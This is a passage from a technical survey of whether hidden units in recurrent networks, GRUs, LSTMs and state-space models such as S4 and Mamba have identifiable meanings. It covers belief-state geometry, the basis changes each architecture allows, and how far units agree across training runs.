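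Another source repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a 1 if exactly one of them was 1 and a 0 otherwise. There are 36 different ideal beliefs about this source, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next symbol. A network that stored only its next prediction could represent those beliefs identically. But distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear relation). When they were compared with distances between next-symbol predictions, R² was only 0.31. The full arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activity of all layers.

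The case for such states should be stronger in a recurrent network. Its hidden state is its only record of past inputs, so if two histories that lead to different futures produce the same hidden state, no later step can tell them apart. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network must keep all the information relevant to the whole future to predict each next symbol as well as possible. The theorem doesn't require the network to store this information in a linear form.

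In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) looked for the linear form in plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and transformers. Each network had four layers of 64 units. They trained each type on four sources, using sequences of eight symbols, and fitted an affine map from the activity of all layers to the ideal states.

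The data are ordinary strings of symbols, and "quantum" in the title refers to the mathematics that describes their sources. A hidden Markov model of one source, the Bloch Walk, would need infinitely many hidden states, but three numbers are enough if they don't have to be probabilities of hidden states. Units then have no finite list of hidden states to stand for. The predictions are still well defined, and the probabilities of three suitable tests could serve as coordinates.

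Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between ideal states with the angles between the states recovered from the networks. For LSTMs and transformers on three of the sources, R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. As a rival explanation, they tested an approximation that remembers only the last three symbols. Its R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk. Plain recurrent networks and GRUs also fitted the ideal states better than this approximation. Untrained networks fitted poorly. This comparison matters because the map combines 256 activations and so has many ways to fit. Riechers and colleagues call the geometry universal, but they used the same random seed throughout, so their results are better evidence of agreement across architectures than across training runs.

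The angles are also less informative than they look, because Riechers and colleagues measured them after applying the fitted map. In the quiet-or-active example, certainty of "quiet" and certainty of "active" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the belief coordinates, at right angles to each other. In the coordinates P(0) and P(1), they become (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which are 45 degrees apart. A fitted map can produce the right angle whichever coordinates the network stores. Riechers and colleagues state that the geometry is unique only up to a linear transformation. Their results therefore support claims about which states the network distinguishes and which weighted sums recover the beliefs, but not about which belief any particular unit represents.

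### Explaining a network without naming its units

In *Automata in Space*, Llarena (2024) argues that a network can be explained without assigning meanings to its units. Llarena trained very small networks, including plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, to recognise three sets of binary strings: those with an odd number of 1s, those with at least one 1, and those with no 0s. Llarena trained them on every string of up to 12 symbols, tested them on strings of 19 to 24 symbols, and kept only those that made no errors. Llarena then plotted the hidden states of these networks as they read a string.

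The weighted automata visited as many points as the ordinary automaton has states, but the recurrent networks often visited more. For example, a network might use several points for "odd", all on the same side of the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Llarena treats points on the same side as one state and concludes that a causal explanation of how the networks solve the task can be complete without naming dimensions or giving neurons functional roles.

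Llarena acknowledges that giving the same output now is a weaker condition than Myhill and Nerode's, which covers all continuations. For these three tasks, the difference doesn't matter if the network is correct on every string, because each smallest automaton has one accepting and one rejecting state. It would matter if the network had to accept strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The network should reject strings with one or two 1s, but one more 1 makes the total a multiple of three only if there were already two, so merging these histories by their current output would destroy the explanation.

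The conclusion is reasonable for networks this small and tasks this simple. But it is about what an explanation must include, and a unit could have a definite role that the explanation leaves out.

### Where the definition runs out

We can know which states a network distinguishes without knowing how it gets from one to the next. Llarena's feedforward networks recognise strings with at least one 1 by counting the 1s, although the task needs only two states. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether their transformers carry out anything like the updating of beliefs. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts the source with the two random bits, although the beliefs don't appear in linear form. The linear form in trained networks is therefore a finding about training and doesn't follow from the definition of a state.

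The definition of a state also depends on which predictions we use. The network's own outputs give an exact definition, but small errors in them can put nearly every history in its own class. The source's true probabilities, used in the belief experiments, give cleaner classes, but an imperfect network's states may not match them.

Similar predictions don't by themselves sort histories into states, because two histories can each be close to a third without being close to each other. After a 1 and three 0s, the quiet-or-active source emits another 1 with probability 0.189. After four 0s the probability is 0.170, and after five it is 0.161. With a tolerance of 0.02, three 0s match four and four match five, but three don't match five. To group these histories into states, we have to draw a boundary somewhere, and the data don't determine where. Methods that learn weighted automata from data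 require a similar choice, because noise usually gives the estimated Hankel matrix full rank. In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, the researcher first chooses the number of units.

Networks trained on natural language are further from the ideal case. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states, and they expect that a full description of beliefs for realistic data would need more dimensions than the network has. The network would have to compress its beliefs and lose some distinctions between histories. Shai and colleagues leave open which distinctions it would keep.

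## How much freedom each architecture leaves

A network can store the same belief state in many different coordinates, so the predictive view doesn't determine what its units are. The update rule determines which other coordinates would fit the same architecture. For most architectures, a few lines of algebra show which changes of basis are allowed, so people who accept only basis-independent facts and people who think the nonlinearity fixes the units can agree on this point.

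### A test for allowed transformations

A plain recurrent network computes x_t = s(A x_(t−1) + B u_t + b), where b holds the biases. Call the sum inside the activation function the total, v. If we want to store Tx instead of x, the new state has to be T s(v). This fits the architecture if some matrix G satisfies

T s(v) = s(G v) for every v

The new network then has recurrent weights G A T⁻¹, input weights G B, biases G b and readout weights C T⁻¹. Zhao and colleagues state this test for feedforward networks. The recurrent version also needs the T⁻¹ after A, because each state returns as an input at the next step.

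If s is linear, every invertible T satisfies the condition with G = T, as in the two-unit model. Attar, Aboussalah and Hibat-Allah (2026) prove in *Quantum Geometric Tensor Preconditioning for Stable Training of Recurrent Neural Quantum States* that this freedom remains when a softmax turns a linear recurrent network's outputs into probabilities. A nonlinearity after the readout therefore doesn't restrict the hidden basis. They add that a GRU doesn't in general have this full freedom.

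If s is tanh, only signed permutations pass, in line with Albertini and Sontag's theorem.

### ReLU networks

For any positive c, ReLU(cv) = c ReLU(v). We can therefore scale a ReLU unit's activation by c without changing the network's output, by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. The identity fails for negative c. For example, when c = −1 and v = 1, ReLU(cv) is 0 but c ReLU(v) is −1.

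Mixing units also fails. Suppose the new units should store x₁ + x₂ and x₂. When both old totals, v₁ and v₂, are positive, ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the new totals must be v₁ + v₂ and v₂. If the old totals are −1 and 1, the old units store 0 and 1, so the new units should store 1 and 1. But the new totals are 0 and 1, so the new units store 0 and 1 instead. Similar checks rule out every other mixture, leaving only reordering and positive rescaling.

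Rescaling can change which of two units has the larger activation, but not which units are at zero. It also preserves the product of the weights around any loop of units, including a single unit's weight to itself, because each unit's scale factor c cancels.

Some ReLU networks have further freedom that the test doesn't detect. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit with an input weight of 0. It always outputs 0 whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one version into the other. They also cite experiments on feedforward networks in which this hidden freedom was less likely with wider layers and more likely with greater depth.

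### Gates multiply unit by unit

A GRU replaces part of its old state at each step:

h_t = z ⊙ h_(t−1) + (1 − z) ⊙ tanh(W u_t + V(r ⊙ h_(t−1)) + b)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The network computes the gates z and r, whose entries are between 0 and 1, from the input and the old state. A unit keeps its old value if its entry of z is 1 and takes the new value if that entry is 0.

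The result for GRUs follows from this equation. With two units, the first term multiplies the state by a matrix with z₁ and z₂ on its diagonal. In sum-and-difference coordinates, this matrix becomes

[[(z₁ + z₂)/2, (z₁ − z₂)/2], [(z₁ − z₂)/2, (z₁ + z₂)/2]]

Mixing a GRU's hidden units through a change of basis adds off-diagonal entries to the diagonal matrix of gate values, unless the mixed units have equal gates. The GRU can't represent these entries because its gates act on each unit separately. If the gates vary independently, the only changes of basis left are reordering and rescaling the units. The tanh then limits rescaling to sign flips. Flipping a unit's sign leaves the gates unchanged as long as we also flip the sign of the weights from that unit to the gates.

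In an LSTM, each entry of the hidden vector is a gate times the tanh of the matching entry of the memory vector, so we have to reorder both vectors in the same way, and flipping the sign of a memory entry also flips the sign of the hidden entry. Otherwise the derivation is the same. If an LSTM has a unit whose value rises along a line of text, an equivalent LSTM can have one whose value falls, and we have no reason to call either version the correct one.

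These derivations cover only changes of basis. Proving that a GRU's or LSTM's behaviour determines its weights would require a theorem like Albertini and Sontag's.

### Nonlinear networks that allow rotations

All the activation functions above act on each unit separately. Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, built recurrent networks whose activation function acts on a group of entries together. It changes the length of the group's vector from |v| to tanh(|v|) and keeps its direction:

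s(v) = tanh(|v|) v / |v|

If a group has totals (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, the network's radial function stores (0.457, 0.609), which has length 0.762. If we rotate the axes so that the totals become (1, 0), it stores (0.762, 0), which is the old state in the rotated axes. Ordinary tanh would store (0.537, 0.664), which becomes (0.853, −0.031) in the rotated axes. But applying tanh to the rotated totals gives (0.762, 0), so its result depends on the choice of axes, while the radial function's does not.

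The recurrent weights determine whether each group can rotate separately, and we can derive the answer for the two forms of weights that Iqbal and colleagues describe. In one, each unit is a complex number, or a pair of real entries, and the recurrent weights can be any complex matrix. Multiplying a unit by a complex number of length 1 rotates its pair, and changing the weights can compensate for each unit's rotation separately. A network with 32 complex units therefore has 32 free angles.

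In the other form, the groups are blocks of k entries, and a single real number connects one block to another. If we rotated one block but not its neighbour, the connection between them would have to include a rotation, which a single number can't represent. All connected blocks must therefore share one rotation, though each can also flip its sign. With k = 24, the largest size that Iqbal and colleagues mention for their image task, this shared rotation has 276 degrees of freedom.

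Zhao and colleagues list the extreme case, in which the activation function depends on the length of the whole hidden vector and any rotation of all the units is allowed. So a network can be nonlinear without having preferred axes. Tanh fixes the units of a network because it acts on each one separately.

The rotation also appears to help with memory. In one task, networks had to reproduce ten symbols after a delay of up to 25 steps. Across ten random seeds, networks with 32 complex units did far better than ordinary ones with 32 or 64 real units. Iqbal and colleagues explain that rotating all the units of a starting state by the same angle rotates every later state by that angle, as long as no further input breaks the symmetry, so the angle can carry information. A unit's angle depends on the choice of axes. The difference between its angles after two different inputs is more informative,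 because rotating the axes changes both angles equally.

A GRU can also have complex units and gates that depend only on the lengths of those units, so rotating a unit doesn't affect the gates. Gating therefore restricts the basis to the individual units, but it doesn't fix the axes within a complex unit.

### S4 and its starting coordinates

The state-space models used for language update their state linearly, so the freedom to change their hidden coordinates depends on the form of their update matrices. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* proves the continuous-time version of the cancellation in the two-unit model and applies it to a model whose starting coordinates were designed to have a meaning.

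The design comes from HiPPO, a theory of how a linear model can store the history of its input. It supplies a particular update matrix, and this choice matters. On a task of recognising handwritten digits one pixel at a time, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix had raised accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent in earlier work. With two units and the matching input weights, the model is

x₁′ = −x₁ + u, and x₂′ = −1.73x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.73u

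where x₁′ is the rate at which x₁ changes. Solving these equations shows what the units store. An input from s time units ago contributes to unit 1 with weight e^(−s), so unit 1 is a fading average of the past. It contributes to unit 2 with weight 1.73e^(−s)(2e^(−s) − 1), which is positive for inputs more recent than 0.69 time units and negative for older ones. Unit 2 therefore compares the recent past with the more distant past. If the input stays at 1, unit 1 settles at 1 and unit 2 at 0.

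With more units, the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial fitted to the whole past, on a time axis that compresses distant events. Unit 1 holds the constant term, unit 2 describes the trend, and later units describe finer detail, so each unit has a precise meaning before training, which is rare for hidden units.

In the two-unit HiPPO model, a change of basis removes the meaning of unit 2, which holds the trend. The model's modes fade as e^(−s) and e^(−2s). If we store each mode in its own unit, the two units hold fading averages with different speeds. The trend is then 3.46 times the fast average minus 1.73 times the slow one, so no single unit holds it, although the output is the same. Training can also remove the meaning without a change of basis, because gradient descent changes the update matrix.

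Storing the modes of a large HiPPO model separately would make it fast, and this basis is mathematically allowed, but rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic would ruin the result. The matrix that separates the modes of an N-unit model has entries as large as about 2^(4N/3), which has 103 digits when N is 256. S4 instead splits the HiPPO matrix into a part that a complex rotation can make diagonal and a small correction. In the rotated coordinates, the update matrix is a diagonal matrix minus the outer product of two vectors.

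This stored form has less freedom than a general linear model, but still too much for us to identify the units. Counting parameters gives a rough measure of that freedom. With a fixed step size, one channel of S4 stores five lists of N numbers: the diagonal, the two vectors of the correction, the input weights and the readout weights. A minimal model's behaviour determines only 2N quantities, so about 3N degrees of freedom remain. For N = 64, that is about 192, compared with 4,096 for a full matrix.

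### Mamba's decay rates

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, write out Mamba's update. Each layer has many channels and keeps N numbers for each one, so its recurrent state is a table with a row for each channel. One row follows

h_t = a_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + x_t Δ_t B_t, and y_t = h_t · C_t

Here x_t is the channel's input and the dot denotes the dot product. The vector a_t = exp(Δ_t A) contains N decay factors, where A is a set of fixed rates and Δ_t is a step size. The layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the current input. Each channel has its own step size and rates, but all channels share B_t and C_t.

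Every row uses the same B_t and C_t, so a change of basis has to apply to all rows alike. The decay factors act entry by entry, so the transformed update still has to be diagonal. Sum-and-difference coordinates would need weights between entries, as in the GRU, but Mamba has no such weights. We can still reorder the columns of the table, or rescale a column by multiplying its entry of B_t by a nonzero number and dividing its entry of C_t by the same number. If two columns have equal rates in every channel, we can also mix them freely.

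A column of Mamba's state is therefore more like a mode than like a tanh unit. Its decay isn't constant, because the step size Δ_t depends on the input. Doubling Δ_t changes decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.81 and 0.25, but the ratio of the underlying rates stays at 0.152, whatever the input and however we rescale the columns.

The rows have even less freedom. Mamba applies SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to each channel before the recurrence and multiplies each channel by its own gate afterwards. We can renumber the channels, but mixing them would change the outputs.

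### One decay for a whole head

Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, with one decay factor a_t per head. A change of basis doesn't affect this factor, as in the linear model with two equal decay rates, so it no longer restricts the columns. Replacing B_t with T B_t and C_t with (T⁻¹)ᵀ C_t leaves the outputs the same for any invertible T. Without decay, this layer is linear attention, which Koren and colleagues obtain by removing the decay, gates and other nonlinearities from Mamba. B_t then acts like a key that labels a stored value, and C_t like a query that looks it up. Zhao and colleagues list the same freedom for the queries and keys of ordinary attention.

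Suppose one channel stores the number 6 under the label A and 3 under B. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), its state is (6, 3), and each unit holds one number. The sum-and-difference matrix turns the keys into (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the state into (9, 3). The new query for A, (0.5, 0.5), gives 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, and the new query for B, (0.5, −0.5), gives 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. The layer still recalls both numbers, but neither unit holds the number for A by itself.

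Koren and colleagues had to deal with this freedom in trained models. Their task presents pairs of symbols and later asks for the partner of each first symbol. They designed weights that solve it, but equivalent weights would work equally well, so they examined the products of the matrices along each path from input symbols to keys, queries and outputs, which a change of hidden basis doesn't affect. In a linear Mamba trained on the task, these products had almost exactly the predicted block structure, with queries matching stored keys and the layer returning the values that followed them. Within the blocks, the patterns were more complicated than in the design.

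The recurrent state looked random, but converting it back to the vocabulary produced something resembling a table of the stored pairs. This is unusually direct evidence about a recurrent state, because it explains how the model stores facts without relying on individual entries. But the explanation comes from a simplified model and an artificial task. Full Mamba models followed a similar curve relating accuracy to state size, which is consistent with the same mechanism but doesn't establish it.

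The freedom shrinks if a layer processes B_t and C_t further before using them. If it applies SiLU to every entry of both, only reordering remains, because SiLU doesn't commute with sign flips, rescaling or mixing. If it scales each vector to length 1, rotations remain. A short convolution with a different filter for each entry rules out general mixing but allows rescaling. How much freedom a particular model leaves can therefore depend on a line or two of its code, even if its recurrence has a single decay factor.

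### Delta-rule layers

Linear attention adds each new value to whatever its state already holds. If the model above stores 8 under A after storing 6, a query for A returns 14. Delta-rule layers, such as DeltaNet, correct the stored value instead. A gated version also lets the whole state decay. For one channel, its update is

h_t = a_t (h_(t−1) − β_t (h_(t−1) · k_t) k_t) + β_t v_t k_t

Here k_t is the key, v_t is the new value, and β_t controls how much of the old value the layer replaces. The layer computes h_(t−1) · k_t to read the value already stored under the key.

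This reading step restricts our choice of basis. Linear attention writes with keys and reads with queries, so we can transform the two differently, but this layer uses the same key for both. In the sum-and-difference version, the state is (9, 3) and the key for A is (1, 1), so the layer would read 12 instead of 6 and remove too much. If we divide the matrix by √2, so that it reflects without stretching, the state becomes (6.36, 2.12), the key becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the layer correctly reads 6.

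In general, the update keeps its form only if T preserves dot products between states and keys, which leaves rotations. Scaling keys to length 1 doesn't restrict T further, since rotations preserve length. Applying SiLU to each entry of the key before scaling would again restrict T to reordering entries. Without SiLU, a rotation can mix every entry of a row, so the delta rule by itself doesn't give single state entries a meaning.

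### Recurrent states and other activations

A claim about a coordinate of a state-space language model may refer to a layer's recurrent state, its channels, or the vector that passes from layer to layer. SiLU and the gates act on each channel separately. The transformations that leave the model's output unchanged differ among these three sets of numbers.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve state-space models by multiplying selected activations by a constant. In Mamba-130M, they selected the coordinates that varied most across inputs and kept those whose removal noticeably affected next-word prediction. They multiplied these by 5 or 2, depending on how much removing them hurt the model. Performance rose by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks.

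The paper calls the measured vectors hidden states, but they appear to be layer activations. The selected set contains 668 of 768 coordinates, and 768 is the width the paper gives for the model's embeddings, whereas Mamba's recurrent state has N numbers for each channel. The set is also too large to reveal much about single units, because amplifying 87 per cent of the coordinates is close to amplifying the whole vector. The benefit may be real, but it doesn't show that each coordinate has its own role.

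Other studies that Mohan and colleagues review locate facts in Mamba, or steer the model by adding vectors to its activations. These methods can be useful without identifying what an entry of the recurrent state does. Researchers can draw conclusions about the state only by measuring it directly or calculating its effects from the recurrence matrices.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025) take the second approach in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*. They measure a word's influence by adding up the sizes of its contributions to a layer's current and later outputs. Each contribution is the product of the input matrix at the word's position, any update matrices in between, and the readout matrix at the output's position. Every T cancels in this product, so the score doesn't depend on the state's coordinates, whereas a score that added up the sizes of the hidden states would.

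In three Mamba models, Mabrok and Zafari found that recent words had more influence, mostly in the middle and late layers. Content words ranked above function words in only one of the models, which is weak evidence for a general pattern. Their derivation also starts from image models that average the outputs at all positions, whereas a language model predicts the next word from the output at one position. The coordinates cancel in both cases, but it is less clear whether the score measures what matters for a particular prediction.

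### Allowed transformations by architecture

The entries below assume typical weights. Reordering is possible in every row, and "derived" means that the result follows from the update equation.

| Architecture | Allowed transformations | Is "unit i" defined? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full update matrix | Any invertible matrix | No | Kalman's theorem |
| Plain tanh network | Sign flips | Up to order and sign | Albertini and Sontag |
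| Plain ReLU network | Positive rescaling | Up to order and scale | Zhao and colleagues, extended to recurrence |
| GRU and LSTM | Sign flips | Up to order and sign | Derived |
| Radial, complex units | A separate rotation for each unit | The complex unit is, its two real entries aren't | Derived |
| Radial, blocks of k entries | One rotation for all blocks, plus sign flips of blocks | The block is, its entries aren't | Derived |
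| S4, as stored | About 3N degrees of freedom per channel | No | Derived from a parameter count |
| Mamba, different decay rates | Rescaling of state columns | Up to order and scale | Derived |
| Mamba-2 and linear attention, B_t and C_t used directly | Any invertible matrix on the state columns | No, though a channel may be | Derived |
| Mamba-2 and linear attention, SiLU on each entry of B_t and C_t | Reordering only | Up to order | Derived |
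| Gated delta rule, no activation on key entries | Rotations of the state columns | No, though a channel may be | Derived |

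## Whether units are fixed in trained networks

The table lists the transformations allowed for typical weights, and the tanh theorem assumes that two networks agree on every possible input. A trained network's units may be less firmly fixed than the theorem suggests if the network has more units than it needs, uses only the nearly linear part of tanh, or receives only the inputs of one task. Even if the network's behaviour fixes its units, another training run may produce a network with different ones.

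### Spare units

Albertini and Sontag's conditions exclude silent and duplicate units, but a large trained network may well have both. Suppose we split unit 1 of the tanh version of the two-unit model into two copies, each with an input weight of 2. The recurrent weights from the two copies to each of them can take any values that add up to 0.9. If both copies receive the same total at every step, they always hold the same value, and the output doesn't change as long as their readout weights add up to 1. Those weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, so the network's behaviour no longer determines how much either copy contributes to the output.

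Theiss and colleagues take a network with one hidden layer and consider every network, of any width, that we can reach from it by adding, duplicating, rescaling or removing units without changing the function. For tanh, each unit of the smallest such network reappears in all the others, up to sign. The guarantee for ReLU is weaker, because the other networks need only contain at least one of the original unit and a unit that responds on the opposite side. Since ReLU(v) = v + ReLU(−v), the second can replace the first if other units supply the linear term v.

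Theiss and colleagues haven't proved their result for recurrent networks. Some of it carries over, because the first time step of a recurrent network whose hidden state starts at zero is a network with one hidden layer. Any larger tanh network that behaves like the two-unit model must therefore have at least one unit with an input weight of 2 or −2, and at least one with 1 or −1. From the second time step on, each unit's value also depends on the recurrent weights, so a proof would have to show that the same unit continues to match. Theiss and colleagues also don't claim that their steps for turning one network into another connect every pair of networks that compute the same function.

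Even if the original units persist, they can be hard to find. One example is a ReLU network that needs two hidden units and receives ten inputs, none of which is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. By a formula in the paper, 44 spare units are enough to make the similarities between the hidden responses to these inputs correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any pattern we choose. The network still computes the same function, and as few as two of its 46 units may be computing it.

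Penalising squared weights discourages unused units, but it doesn't always discourage duplicates. In a feedforward tanh network, a unit with an input weight of 1 and a readout weight of 2 has a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. Two units that each have an input weight of 1 and a readout weight of 1 compute the same function, with a total penalty of 4.

### Networks that are almost linear

We can identify tanh units from behaviour only because tanh is curved, and it is nearly linear close to zero. With an input of 0.05, the tanh version of the two-unit model outputs 0.1246 as first written and 0.1242 in the sum-and-difference form, while the linear model outputs 0.125. Since tanh(x) is about x − x³/3 for small x, the two tanh versions differ by about 4u³ for a small input u, so halving the input reduces the difference to about an eighth.

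Because of noise, detecting such differences can take many measurements. If each measured output has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, reducing the standard error to half the difference between the versions takes about 1,600 measurements at an input of 0.05, but only about 28 at an input of 0.1.

The inputs themselves don't have to be small. If we divide the input weights of both versions by 20 and multiply their readout weights by 20, an input of 1 produces outputs of 2.493 and 2.483. A network that works in this range has nearly the same freedom as a linear model. Its behaviour determines its decay rates fairly well but constrains its units only weakly.

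In *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) studied how much nonlinearity memory tasks require. They trained recurrent networks and varied how many units pass through a ReLU, from none to all. One task required the network to recall eight symbols after 200 steps without input. Linear networks did better than chance, one ReLU unit was often enough for perfect recall, and adding more made recall worse. In another task, a cue at the start determined whether the network had to reverse its decision rule. Linear networks stayed at 50 per cent accuracy however many units they had, while a network with one linear unit and one ReLU unit reached up to 96 per cent.

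We can mix the linear units freely among themselves, but not with a ReLU unit. In a network with 99 linear units and one ReLU unit, this mixing has 9,801 degrees of freedom, and only the ReLU unit is fixed, up to scale. Even a ReLU unit restricts the basis only if its value sometimes changes sign. During recall, networks with ten ReLU units mostly used a small number of the 1,024 possible sign combinations.

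Brenner and Koppe also trained networks to classify film reviews by sentiment, and the number of ReLU units made little difference. In the network they analysed, a single direction accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in hidden activity and lined up almost exactly with the slowest mode. The units therefore varied mostly with one running total. A researcher could have found many "sentiment units" in this network, but they wouldn't have had separate roles.

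These results are only indirect evidence about tanh networks, because Brenner and Koppe built linear units into the architecture. A tanh unit is linear only if training leaves it in the middle of its range.

### Inputs limited to one task

Many tasks use only a few of the input values that the tanh theorem relies on. If the two-unit tanh model only ever receives inputs of −1, 0 and 1, its first response gives only one number, 1.345. A single unit with an input weight of 2 and a readout weight of 1.395 gives the same number. Later outputs provide more information, but only a little when the task has few inputs and short sequences.

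Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, tested how much of a trained network's recurrent matrix he could remove without affecting the task. He first rotated the matrix into Schur form, in which every entry below the diagonal is zero except inside the two-by-two blocks that represent oscillations. In the small example [[0.9, 0.3], [0, 0.5]], the diagonal entries 0.9 and 0.5 are decay rates, and the 0.3 is a coupling that lets the second direction influence the first but not the reverse. Setting the 0.3 to zero removes this influence without changing the decay rates. Dräger set groups of such couplings to zero, rotated the matrix back, and ran the network with its original input and readout weights.

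The networks had 72 tanh units and performed a copy task. They received eight symbols, each made of eight values of −1 or 1, and then had to keep reproducing the sequence without input. In one network, 64 directions had eigenvalues with magnitudes close to the largest, and the other eight had smaller ones. Removing the couplings among these eight left accuracy at 1.00, but removing those from the eight into the 64 reduced it to about 0.64 (chance is 0.5). A second network, whose construction left almost no such couplings, lost no accuracy under the same removals.

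The harmless removal affected at most 28 one-way couplings, those among eight directions, out of more than 2,500 in the whole matrix. The 64 large eigenvalues also match the 64 values that the network had to remember, so the other eight directions may have contributed little, a possibility Dräger raises himself. A network trained on a simple task may use only some of its directions, and removing couplings among the others will preserve performance whatever role the remaining couplings play. His experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the couplings have no computational role.

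He repeated the removals in 64-unit networks on three other tasks, with three training runs for each. The table gives error as a share of the target's variance, so a network that always output its average would score 1.

| Task | Error before removal | Added by removing couplings among the weaker directions | Added by removing couplings from weaker to stronger directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering three binary values | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
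| Generating a sine wave | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Adding up one of two inputs, chosen by a cue | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

One copy network still worked without a kind of coupling that was essential for generating a sine wave, so we can't tell from the Schur form alone which weights are redundant. We also learn more about weights than about units from these experiments. If the state never enters the directions that a removal affects, the removal changes many of the stored weights but leaves each unit's activity on the task the same.

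### Do training runs find the same solution?

Researchers who compare training runs have mostly asked whether networks share dynamics, and less often whether they share units. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 random seeds for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes, and four strengths of weight penalty.

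When remembering three binary values, a representative network stored each of the eight possible combinations at its own stable fixed point. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state from one memory to another. A linear model has at most one isolated fixed point, so a network that uses this solution must operate outside the nearly linear range of its activation function. More than 90 per cent of the networks had the same number of fixed points, and the pattern of routes between them varied little across architectures.

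The geometry of hidden activity varied more. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured it by reducing each network's activity to its main directions, then finding the weighted sums of activity along those directions that correlated most strongly between two networks. Networks clustered by architecture and activation function on the resulting similarity scores. On the task of adding up a chosen input, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task in the same way.

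Both comparisons ignore rotations of the hidden state, so neither was designed to match single units. But the geometric score can show that units don't match. If two networks had the same units in a different order, the same weighted sums would exist in both and the score would be perfect. The scores between architectures were imperfect, so those networks don't have the same units in a different order.

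Runs within one architecture can agree much more closely. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 tanh networks to add up whichever of two noisy inputs a cue selected. They used ten random seeds for each of four scales of starting weights. In all 40 networks, the state moved along lines of nearly fixed points, one line for each cue, and weighted sums of one network's units predicted another network's activity almost perfectly.

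The task doesn't require this solution. Qian and Pehlevan trained further networks and penalized them for how well their activity predicted an earlier network's. These networks solved the task with oscillations, and similar networks remembered three binary values without stable fixed points. If the penalty had instead applied to how well the earlier network's activity predicted the new one's, the new network could have kept the old solution and lowered the penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity in its spare units.

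Other studies found variety without such a penalty. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions in networks with identical training settings, though they fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes several internal structures for the same task and error measure. Some group-level features recurred. For example, the population that produced the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent in most runs.

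The penalty used in training also affects which solution a network learns. According to *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026), penalising large weights leads to a memory that uses one common direction for input, storage and readout, while penalising high activity spreads the memory over many modes. Comparing runs with the same penalty may therefore overstate how far the task determines the solution.

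Even complete agreement on dynamics doesn't imply that units recur. Dinc and colleagues give a clear example of why. In the simplest version of their model, one latent variable κ carries the memory. Each unit i has a weight m_i, which determines how strongly κ drives it, and a weight n_i, which determines how strongly it drives κ in return. Without input, κ changes at a rate proportional to

−κ + the average of n_i tanh(m_i κ) over all units

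With enough units, this average depends on how the pairs (m_i, n_i) are distributed and hardly at all on any one pair. Dinc and colleagues found that the weights in trained networks of 100 units looked like random draws from a common distribution. They then built much larger networks by drawing new pairs from a distribution based on the trained ones. Two such networks can store a memory in the same way without sharing any units. The averaging isn't always accurate, though, and longer memories need more units. About a thousand units were enough for a memory lasting roughly a millisecond, the timescale of the units themselves, but a memory lasting seconds needed about a million.

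### Matching units and rotating the axes

We could look for shared units by pairing each unit in one network with a unit in another and measuring the correlations. But high correlations can be misleading, as the two linear versions of the two-unit model show. If both receive the same random inputs, independent from step to step, the best pairing has an average correlation of 0.88, even though the second version mixes the two memories. The correlation is high because all the units respond to the same inputs, so it means little without a baseline.

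Two papers from 2023 applied such scores to image classifiers and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) first tested whether the choice of basis matters. They took a network with 92 per cent accuracy, randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer, and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining couldn't undo the rotation, although in a linear network the next layer could have done so. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

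This is good evidence that the axes matter to a network once its earlier weights are in place, but it doesn't show that another run would find the same axes. When Brown and colleagues paired the units of separately trained networks, the correlation between paired units stayed far below 1 and hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, except when the networks were at their narrowest.

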